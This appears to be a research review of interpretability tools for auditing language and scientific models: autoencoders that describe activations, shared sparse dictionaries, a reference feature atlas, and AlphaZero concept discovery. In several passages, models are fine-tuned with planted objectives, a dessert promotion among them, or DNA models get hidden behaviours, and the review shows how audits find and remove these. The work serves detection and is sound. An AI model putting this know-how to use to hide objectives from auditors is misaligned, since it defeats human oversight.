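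A natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked a question. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that one language model turns the activation into a description, and a second turns the description back into an activation. Both begin as copies of the target model, and training rewards them for a small reconstruction error. The version in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) is trained first on supervised examples for Qwen3-8B, then with 500 rounds of reinforcement learning on web text. The descriptions contain false claims about the target model's input, and *From Correlation to Cause* reports that such claims don't become rarer with training.

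One reader can serve several language models. In *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026), each model gets its own adapter, which converts its activations into vectors that the reader can take as input. Training has two stages:

1. The adapter learns to make the reader reproduce the text that led to the activation, using 469,000 examples.
2. The adapter and the reader learn to answer questions about that text, using 950,000 questions with answers.

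For a new model, researchers can keep the reader fixed and train only an adapter. With an adapter, a reader tuned on Llama's activations described Qwen3's activations about as well as one tuned on Qwen3 itself, scoring 0.347 against 0.344 for similarity in meaning to the reference answers. Neither was very accurate, and their answers to factual questions scored only 0.23 to 0.24 out of 1 for overlap in wording.

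The main doubt about all such readers is whether they describe what the target model represents or just guess the text it was reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) calls this objection text inversion and offers some evidence against it, using models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. Readers trained on the original models, and not adjusted for the fine-tuned ones, named the secret word at 14 to 27% of positions. The word wasn't in the text, although the hints may have helped. However, *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding that publicly released autoencoders largely summarise their input.

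Training a reader for a protein model would be much harder. In the first stage, the text to reproduce would be a string of amino acids, so the adapter would learn to report the sequence. In the second stage, someone would have to supply correct answers. The explainer models in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), for example, learn from explanations that an outside procedure provides. For proteins, the answers would mostly come from databases. The reader would learn to give database labels in full sentences, but it could not learn from any database whether an activation has anything to do with people.

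A natural language autoencoder wouldn't need answers, but a copy of a protein model can't write English. The auditor would have to connect a separate language model and start with example descriptions. After that, the reward wouldn't require the descriptions to be true. The two halves of the autoencoder could reduce the reconstruction error by spelling out amino acids or by using ordinary English words as a code.

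A protein network can be connected to a language model. *Prot2Chat* (2025) compresses the output of a protein encoder into a small set of vectors and gives them to a language model along with a question. But good answers wouldn't show that the language model is using what the encoder has learned. In *PPI2Text*, models with pretrained protein encoders did only slightly better than Qwen3 given the raw sequences. *QProtFuse* (2026) cites work in which looking up similar proteins beat language models built for proteins. An auditor could check by training a second language model on the output of a protein encoder with random weights. If its descriptions were as good, the first model was probably describing the sequence rather than what the encoder had learned.

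### Borrowed labels and database labels

Databases are the better source of labels for biological concepts because their annotations apply directly to the scientific model's inputs, but their coverage is uneven. In *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, latents in the large version of ESM-2 covered 76% of the protein domains tested but only 49% of all the concepts. A language model can fill gaps without matching, as GPT-5 did for the ESMC latents that Hu and colleagues used. Matching would be worth the extra work only for concepts that databases lack, and those concepts tend to lack shared inputs too.

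Labels from either source need testing on new inputs. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) turns each label that a language model proposes into a falsifiable prediction. It also shows that a common filter, which keeps only the latents that recur across SAE seeds, discarded four of the five latents found for functional sites, including all three for zinc.

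| | Labels from databases | Labels borrowed from a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs needed | Sequences, molecules or cells that experts have annotated | Strings that both models can read, or objects with written descriptions. Alignment by geometry needs neither, but checking it does |
| Coverage | Recorded biology and chemistry | Not yet measured for scientific models. Limited to concepts that vary across the shared inputs |
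| Concepts about people | None | Present in the language model, but usually with no scientific inputs that would activate them |
| Typical errors | Missing annotations, labels that are too narrow, and latents that detect a protein family instead of the named function | Labels for a correlated property, labels true of every input, and forced matches between unrelated concepts |
| Checks | Held-out annotations, a model with shuffled weights, and interventions | The same checks, plus competing chemical or biological labels, inputs that separate the two properties, and shuffled pairs |

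## Audit trials with a dictionary labelled in advance

Several groups have tried the auditor's procedure on language models. They label one dictionary, freeze it and attach a model that was not used to make it. These trials show how well the labels apply to the new model when the experimenters can read that model's inputs and outputs. An audit of a scientific model is harder because the auditor cannot read them as easily.

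### Attaching an unseen model

Ognev and colleagues attached new models to SharedSAE, their joint dictionary for four small language models. They froze everything belonging to the original models and trained only an encoder, a decoder and biases for the new one. In half of the training steps, the original models select 128 latents for each piece of text, and the new model learns to reconstruct its activations from them. In the other half, the new model selects the latents alone. SharedSAE's original training also had one model select alone in half of the steps, but here that model is always the new one.

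| Model attached | Explained variance, as a share of what a dedicated SAE achieves |
|---|---|
| Each of the original four, attached to a dictionary for the other three | 97–98% |
| Qwen3.5-2B, which has a different architecture | 97% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a tuned version of an original model | 101% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B, from another developer | 101% |

The first row seems to use dedicated SAEs trained for an equally short time. Compared with fully trained dedicated SAEs, the four models reach about 94 to 96%.

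High reconstruction is unsurprising here, because each new model gets its own full-sized SAE and the frozen dictionary only determines which latent should fire when. More importantly, the new latents fire like the old ones. On held-out text, the median correlation between a latent's activation strengths in different models was 0.785, the same as when all four models had trained together.

Simpler maps don't work for every model. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, screened nine language models by fitting a linear map from each one's activations to those of a reference Llama model. They then tested whether the mapped activation identified the right text among 4,096. Four models succeeded at least 98.6% of the time and the other five at most 4.7%, so the researchers dropped those five. One of the rejected models was a Gemma 3 model, although Ognev and colleagues successfully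 attached a smaller Gemma 3. The screen may therefore reject models whose features would match under a better method. If a protein model failed it, the auditor wouldn't know whether the map was inadequate or the features didn't match.

### Whether the labels still fit

A language model wrote labels for 100 of SharedSAE's latents, and Ognev and colleagues scored each label on held-out text in all four models. One score, clarity, measures whether a label is specific and unambiguous. Only 10.6% of the clarity scores (one per label per model) reached the threshold of 0.9. Dedicated SAEs did no better, at 4 to 10%, so the problem lies in automatic labelling rather than in sharing a dictionary. An auditor would have no clear label to carry over for most latents.

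Clear labels transferred fairly well between models. About 17% of latents had a label that passed in at least one model. Together with the 10.6% figure, this implies that those labels passed in 62% of cases, including the models in which they first qualified.

Labels were a worse guide to what a latent does. The researchers scored each latent on how well it detects its concept in the input and how well it produces that concept in the output. Across models, the correlation was 0.52 for detection scores and 0.48 for production scores. A latent's production score in one model therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in production scores in another.

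They also steered each model with 12 labelled latents. Steering at a moderate strength raised the share of continuations containing the labelled concept by 16 to 22 percentage points, while random latents changed it by at most 4 points. Latents for topics such as religion and war reporting worked in most of the models at a higher strength. Latents that detect particular words, such as the names of months, never worked, although their labels were accurate.

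Some of the shared latents are about people. The researchers searched for latents for 13 kinds of high-level concept, using pairs of texts that differ in the concept. They rejected most candidates because their strongest activations followed a related topic rather than the concept itself. The six they kept include latents for praise, for distress or wrongdoing, and for expressions of doubt. These latents fired on similar passages in the models attached later.

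In an earlier trial, *Atlas-Alignment*, Puri, Berend and colleagues (2025) took a labelled SAE for Gemma 2 2B as their reference and fitted a rotation to each new model's activations on 500,000 texts. In one hand-picked example, they combined several reference latents about secrets and deception and used the rotation to find two related units in a Llama model. For a broader test, they chose 100 latents at random and ranked new texts by how strongly the matching direction in the new model responded. Average precision, which is 1 when every text that activates the reference latent comes first, was 0.36 to 0.49, compared with 0.046 by chance. The labels were therefore informative, but an auditor would have to sort through many false alarms.

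### The reference feature atlas

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, designed their method specifically for audits. They train one dictionary of 65,536 latents on a panel of four language models and label it once. To audit a new model, they run the panel and the target on the same text and compute

z = E(h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄)

ĥ = Dz

r = h − ĥ

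where h₁ to h₄ are the panel's activations, E is the frozen encoder and h is the target's activation. They fit only D, the target's decoder, by ridge regression. They then train a second SAE on r, the unmatched remainder. The auditor gets two lists. One contains the labelled latents, ordered by the length of their directions in D. The other contains new latents for what the panel's dictionary missed, and these still need labels.

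Wu and Che built one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, then attached the missing model to each. The table also gives the KL divergence, which measures how much a model's next-token predictions change when the reconstruction replaces its real activations.

| Model | Unexplained variance | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 0.31–0.53 | 0.17–0.44 |
| Mistral, held out | 0.59 | 0.43 |
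| Qwen, held out | 0.73 | 1.25 |

They treat Qwen's large error as a sign of how much of the model the panel does not cover. The unexplained variance is poor evidence for this, because Qwen was also the hardest model to reconstruct when it was in a panel, at 0.53 against 0.35 for Mistral. Leaving a model out raised its unexplained variance by 0.20 for Qwen and 0.24 for Mistral. The KL divergence of the predictions is better evidence, since Qwen's was only about 0.18 when it was in a panel.

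The size of the remainder is an ambiguous audit signal for the same reason. The dictionary leaves a third to a half of the panel members' own variance unexplained, so much of any target's remainder is probably ordinary dictionary error, which may include features that every panel member has but the dictionary missed. The decoder also has to reconstruct the target from the panel's latents alone. When Ognev and colleagues attached two models to SharedSAE in this way, the explained variance was 80% and 88% of what dedicated SAEs achieve, compared with 98% and 97% when the models had their own encoders. An auditor should compare a target's remainder with those of panel members and examine what it contains.

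The labelled part of the atlas passed one causal test. Wu and Che selected latents that distinguish refusing a harmful request from complying with it, and added the latents' directions to the held-out models, which were not used to train the atlas. The share of harmful requests refused rose from 28% to 58% in Mistral and from 74% to 98% in Qwen, and neither model refused any of 100 harmless requests. But they chose the latents by comparing refusals with compliance, so the experiment didn't test the labels.

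### Planted objectives

Wu and Che tested the second dictionary on models with planted objectives. They fine-tuned Mistral and Qwen to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to argue for Ptolemy's epicycles or to advocate the Flying Spaghetti Monster. For each altered model, they fitted the decoder on neutral text and collected answers to prompts that trigger the objective and to harmless control prompts. They then trained the second dictionary, an SAE, on the remainders from those answers and ranked its latents by how much more strongly they fired on the triggered answers than on the control answers.

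A latent for the planted objective came first in every run, on both models. For Mistral, they also tried two other methods:

| Method | Average rank of the first relevant latent | Data used for each new target |
|---|---|---|
| SAE trained on the target | 12 | 400 million tokens |
| Crosscoder trained on the target and Llama | 9 | 400 million tokens |
| Atlas with second dictionary | 1 | about 53,000 tokens for the decoder, 360 answers for the second dictionary |

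Wu and Che attribute the difference to the atlas, which removes common features so that the planted one has its own latent. The training data could also explain the difference. In the dessert trial, 59% of the second dictionary's training positions came from answers to the trigger prompts. The other methods used far more data, presumably mostly general text, in which the dessert would be rare. Under Peng and colleagues' recovery principle, a dictionary finds the features that are common in its training data. Training an ordinary SAE on the same 360 answers would show how much the atlas contributes.

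The trial was also easier than a real audit because the experimenters already had prompts that triggered the objective every time. Anyone who read the answers would have noticed the dessert. The result shows that the method can locate a known behaviour inside the model, but not that it can discover an unknown one.

Subtracting the directions of the six top latents during generation reduced the planted behaviour from 100% of answers to none. The control answers didn't contain the behaviour even before the subtraction, so they couldn't show whether it damaged the model in other ways. Wu and Che acknowledge that the subtraction can make answers generic. Subtracting random directions of the same size would be a better control.

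### Political framing in Qwen

Wu and Che also looked for differences that nobody had planted. They trained a second dictionary on each unaltered model's remainder from neutral text, then ranked its latents by how much more they fired on 96 political answers than on 96 neutral ones. Qwen's top latents concerned emergency powers, suspending the media during unrest, disputed elections and putting law and order before individual rights. Mistral's remainder also contained political latents, though the framing differed. They concerned refusing permits for protests, surveillance against terrorism and sanctions.

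The researchers then suppressed the Qwen latents on two sets of prompts. Qwen had refused every prompt in the first set, and its refusal rate fell to 64%. It had framed every answer in the second set in terms of law and order, and the share of answers with that framing fell to 42%. Answers about mathematics, code, recipes and weather were essentially unchanged. This is decent evidence that the latents affect political answers. But the controls contained no politics, so suppressing the latents might disrupt political answers in general rather than this framing in particular.

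Wu and Che acknowledge that the audit had no known result to recover and that an automatic rubric scored the answers. They found no political prompts on which Qwen started out neutral. They also note that all four panel models came from Western developers, and that a panel with models closer to Qwen might have absorbed the same framing into the shared dictionary. Because any remainder depends on what is chosen as normal, the finding describes Qwen relative to that panel and those prompts.

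### Why the atlas doesn't reach a protein model

In Wu and Che's equations, the code z comes entirely from the panel, so its labels describe what the panel's language models detect in the input. These labels are a reasonable guide to what another language model detects in ordinary text, but when the target is a protein model, they still describe how language models respond to a string of amino acids.

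Suppose a panel latent labelled "exam grades" fires at strength 1 on the letter C. In a protein sequence, C stands for cysteine, an amino acid that can form bonds holding a protein in shape. Of 1,000 positions, 20 are Cs, and the protein model has a feature for bonded cysteines that fires at strength 3 on 15 of them. The least-squares decoder gives "exam grades" a weight of 15 × 3 / 20 = 2.25 on this feature. With that weight, "exam grades" explains about 75% of the feature's variance. The audit would list "exam grades" as a concept that the protein model supports, and only about a quarter of the cysteine feature's variance would be left in the remainder.

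The opposite error, missing a concept the model has learned, is more dangerous. If a panel latent for persuasion never fires on amino acids, it gets a direction of length zero, so the audit would show no support for persuasion in any protein model, even one that had learned it. SharedSAE has the same problem, because the new model's encoder learns from the original models' selections on the same input.

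### A trial on a scientific model

No one appears to have used a dictionary labelled in advance to audit a scientific model for a planted or withheld concept. The closest studies evaluate models by their predictions. In *Poisoning the Genome*, Koilakos, Mouratidis and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) planted hidden behaviours in two kinds of DNA model and compared the outputs with those of clean versions. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares how well protein models trained with and without certain families of viruses predict viral sequences.

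Planting a concept gives the experimenter more control than withholding data, which doesn't guarantee that the model won't learn the concept. *ViroBench* (2026) reports that AIDO.DNA, which was trained without viral sequences, was highly competitive at classifying viruses. The suggested reason is that the genomes of other organisms contain remnants of viral DNA.

Molecules would be the best place to start, because language models can read SMILES strings. A trial could run like this:

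1. End each molecule's string with one of two meaningless symbols, and train three groups of models to predict the strings, including the symbol. In the planted models, one symbol marks molecules that people use as medicines. In clean twins, the experimenters assign the same number of those symbols at random. In decoys, the symbol marks an equally common chemical property.
2. Use a probe trained on the true categories to check that medicines are much easier to detect in the planted models. Medicines have some structures in common, so the clean models may represent part of the concept anyway.
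3. Label the language model's dictionary and fix the rules for a match before anyone examines the chemical models.
4. Give the auditor the models in random order, with new molecules and no symbols. For each model, she reports any concept about people that she finds, or reports none.
5. Strengthen the latent she names. In a planted model, this should make the medicine symbol more likely.

The auditor would be scored on how often she names the planted concept, how often she reports one in a clean twin, and how often she mistakes a decoy's chemical property for a human one. The trials would need at least twenty clean twins. Even if she raised no false alarms in twenty, her true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

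She also needs a control for chance matches, because she is searching so many latents. Suppose she compares one direction in the chemical model with 65,536 unrelated latents on 1,000 molecules. The highest correlation would typically be about 0.14 if the activations behaved like ordinary random noise, and it could be much higher for latents that fire on only a few molecules. To measure the chance level, she could pair the chemical model's activations with the language model's activations for the wrong molecules, repeat the whole attachment and search, and record the best match. After many repetitions, she would accept a match from the correctly paired data only if it beat at least 99% of the best matches from the mismatched pairs. She should swap only molecules of similar length and composition, so that a match can't pass because of those two properties alone.

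Shuffling can't detect a label that names a correlated property instead of the one the latent represents, such as "toxic to people" on a latent for nitro groups, because the correlation is real. The decoys test for this error. The experimenters should also give a second auditor an ordinary SAE for each chemical model, with labels from chemical databases and descriptions written by a language model. If she finds the planted concept as often as the first auditor does, the borrowed dictionary adds nothing.

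The unmatched remainder requires a different panel, because language models would probably explain so little of a chemical model that the remainder would be nearly the whole model. A panel of clean chemical models could take the same inputs and explain much more. The planted concept should then appear, unlabelled, in the remainders of the planted models but not in those of the twins. The DNA models that Koilakos and colleagues altered would suit a similar test, with clean DNA models as the panel.

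Anything that all members of such a panel have learned counts as normal, a limitation Wu and Che point out in their own panel. Most protein models learn from the same few databases. If the choices of the biologists who filled those databases left a trace in every model, that trace could be part of the shared dictionary, and an auditor who searched only the features outside the dictionary would miss it.

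## Concepts with no counterpart in databases or reference models

An auditor can reuse an existing label for a feature only if people or a reference model already have the concept. A good model of cells or proteins may well learn concepts that neither has. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* reports that about 64% of latents in AIDO.Cell, a single-cell model, matched Gene Ontology terms, leaving about a third unlabeled. AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play chess entirely through games against itself, is the best-studied example of a system that could have concepts of its own.

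### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero's neural network takes a chess position and returns a probability for each move and an expected result. A search procedure then uses the network to explore possible continuations. Since the network was trained without human games, any human concept in it must come from chess itself.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used probes to look for such concepts. They defined a concept as a function that assigns a number to a chess position. Some of the functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores features such as king safety and mobility, and they wrote another 116. They calculated these numbers for positions from 100,000 human games, then trained a sparse linear probe for each concept at every block of the network and at many points during AlphaZero's training.

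For many concepts, the probes did badly until about 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. In the trained network, the probes' scores typically rose over the first ten of the 20 blocks and then levelled off. The probe for Stockfish's overall score explained more than 75% of the variance. The researchers also predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from the difference in piece counts, and got roughly the piece values that beginners learn.

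The concepts developed in much the same way in a second training run, but networks with similar concepts can still choose different moves. In one standard opening, two of four runs strongly favored one reply and the other two strongly favored another, though many experts consider the two equally good.

This is good evidence that a network can learn human concepts without human examples. However, people developed those concepts to win the same game AlphaZero was learning. Similarly, biologists study proteins and protein models are trained on them, so the result supports using labels from biological databases more than labels borrowed from a text model.

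The probes explained less about the later blocks. Scores for threats, for example, peaked early and then fell. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the later blocks either select moves or compute features outside the list of probed concepts. In the 2021 preprint, they also split each block's activations into 36 components without using a list of concepts. One component counted the opposing pieces that could move to each square, but most components in later blocks remained unexplained.

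*Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, compared with 50 to 65% for deeper layers. The deeper layers may use concepts that people don't have, or they may store human concepts in a form that the probes can't read.

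### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They couldn't train probes for these, because nobody could label the examples. Instead, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with lines that it rejected, and looked for a direction v that separates them:

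minimise ‖v‖₁, where v · h⁺ₜ ≥ v · h⁻ₜ at every step t

Here h⁺ₜ and h⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, so minimising it favours directions that use few neurons. The inequality needs a positive margin because otherwise v = 0 would satisfy it. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with activations (3, 1) on the preferred line and (1, 2) on the rejected one. With a margin of 1, the solution is v = (0.5, 0), which uses only the first neuron.

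They searched two late layers where AlphaZero's games varied in more ways than human games did. In one of these layers, AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for grandmasters' games.

A direction found this way may apply to only one position or describe something that every strong player knows. Schut and colleagues therefore used two filters:

- *Teachability.* They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, to see if it learned more than it did from random positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
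- *Novelty.* They ran human games and AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network and tried to rebuild v from the main directions of each set of activations. They kept v only if AlphaZero's games consistently gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates passed both filters. A concept that passes the novelty filter fits AlphaZero's games better than human ones, but some people may already know it.

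The researchers then tested whether four grandmasters, all with current or former world championship titles, could learn the concepts. Each grandmaster attempted puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
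|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The grandmasters improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, did equally well on 3 and did worse on 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern would give at least 0.3. The gain is probably still more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than the reported error implies.

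Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because it had so few participants. They also acknowledge that the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. A control group that studied ordinary AlphaZero positions would have tested this, but the study included such a control only for earlier versions of AlphaZero.

The method doesn't name the concepts it finds, so the grandmasters never saw names for them. In one puzzle, AlphaZero attacks with a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreats the bishop. The pawn's new position weakens the opponent's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. Strong players know each of these ideas, but the combination was surprising. If many unnamed concepts combine known ideas in this way, an auditor could partly describe them using labels she already has.

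The novelty filter may be the most useful part for an auditor because it compares two sets of inputs inside one network and needs no reference model. The auditor could run a protein model on sequences from two laboratories, matched for protein family and organism, and look for directions that fit one laboratory's sequences better than the other's. Such a direction could reflect how people chose or processed the data.

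### Discoveries from scientific models

A stronger player or program can check whether an unfamiliar chess idea works, but a new biological idea usually needs an experiment. Cases in which a model's latents led to a laboratory-confirmed discovery are hard to find. *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* describes features from a model of microscope images that correspond to cell types and genetic changes. These matches test the method against known answers, so they are not discoveries.

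The closest case comes from *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, in which the interpretability company Goodfire examines Pleiades, a model of human DNA and the methyl groups attached to it. Prima Mente, which developed Pleiades, had used the model's activations to build a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. The data came from 81 people, about half of them diagnosed with the disease.

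Goodfire trained an SAE on Pleiades's last layer and estimated how much each latent contributed to the Alzheimer's diagnosis. Nine latents accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with DNA fragment length. This was unexpected because earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length.

The researchers tested the idea without Pleiades by building a simple classifier from fragment-length measurements and trying it on 25 people from another study.

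| Information used | Score (0.5 is chance) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Types of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

This is encouraging because the people came from a separate study, but the intervals are too wide to show that fragment length works better than methylation. Goodfire also says that fragment length may reflect how the data were collected rather than the disease, and that only experiments could establish a biological mechanism. An effect of data collection would itself interest a safety auditor, because it would be a trace of what people did.

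These latents could be named because fragment length is easy to measure. The SAE revealed that this known property might matter for a disease. An auditor would have a harder time designing a test for a latent that represents something nobody has measured.

### The selection problem

Matching and joint training both tend to find common concepts, although joint training can keep some private ones, such as DINOv2's latents for geometry. An auditor may care most about rare or private concepts, such as a feature for one laboratory's sequences.

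A defender of matching could argue that missing the unshared features matters little, because the shared ones contain most of the useful biological information. Steenwyk's comparison of ESM-2 and ESM-3 supports this, since the shared latents predicted functional sites much better than the others did. Similarly, Kendiukhov found that biological themes associated with disease were 3.59 times as likely to be among the connections that scGPT and Geneformer share.

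However, both studies measure function by what people have recorded. Suppose a protein model relies equally on ten properties, six of which it shares with another model. If biologists have recorded only those six, the shared latents will account for all of the measured function but only 60% of what the model relies on. This bias is likely because heavily studied protein families have more annotations and may also be more common in both models' training data.

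A fairer test, which requires no annotations, would remove shared and unshared latents separately and compare the damage to the model's predictions. In GPT-2, removing latents that didn't recur across SAE seeds did little harm to predictions, which gives the defender some support. But that experiment compared dictionaries for one model, and an average can hide the importance of a rare latent. If a latent fires at one position in 10,000 and removing it raises the prediction error there by 5, the average error rises by only 0.0005. The auditor should therefore measure the damage on the inputs where each latent fires.

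Chess provides some evidence against the reply. Researchers can measure whether a chess concept is useful without asking if anyone has named it. The concepts that passed Schut and colleagues' novelty filter had already passed a teachability filter, which kept only concepts that helped a weaker network choose better moves. Some concepts that are less typical of human play are therefore useful. Because of this selection, the study can't show how much of AlphaZero's strength depends on them.

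An auditor could also search the unmatched latents, where a private concept is more likely to be, but she would have to interpret them without labels.

### What to do with an unnamed latent

The auditor can start with the inputs that activate the latent. Claye, Marschall and colleagues (2025) note in *Discovering Interpretable Biological Concepts in Single-cell RNA-seq Foundation Models* that people can't readily interpret biological sequences. However, many sequences come with records of who submitted them, when, and from which organism. If the latent predicts the submitter among proteins of the same family and organism, she has evidence that the model represents something related to people, even if she can't say what pattern the latent detects. She should check this link on new sequences, as Lindsey and colleagues did with Evo2's latent for viral DNA.

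To find out whether the model uses the latent, she can remove or strengthen it and record which predictions change, at which positions and by how much. If they change more than when she alters random directions by the same amount, they probably depend on the latent. If nothing changes, the model may not use the latent on those inputs, or other components may compensate for its removal. McGrath and colleagues warn that changing activations can put a network into a state it doesn't normally reach and make its later computations incoherent. Small changes are less likely to do this.

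The auditor can then trace the latent's effects on later latents, as Kendiukhov did in Geneformer and scGPT. If an unnamed latent mostly affects latents for membrane proteins, she learns something about its role. But only about 53% of the 96,892 connections Kendiukhov found were biologically coherent, so a latent's connections may not reliably indicate its meaning. She would also learn little from them if the later latents had no labels either.

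Schut and colleagues linked AlphaZero's new concepts to named ones in a similar way. For example, one new concept had a positive link to Stockfish's measure of how much space White controls. But these links depend partly on how often concepts occur together, so they don't show that one concept affects another.

The auditor could also adapt the grandmaster experiment to test whether people can learn to recognise the concept. She would show biologists some proteins that activate the latent and some that don't, then ask them to sort new ones. A second group would study examples for a different latent, to control for general practice. If the first group did better, people could recognise the concept before anyone had named it. If it didn't, the latent could still be meaningful, since the grandmasters failed to improve on 5 of the 13 chess concepts.
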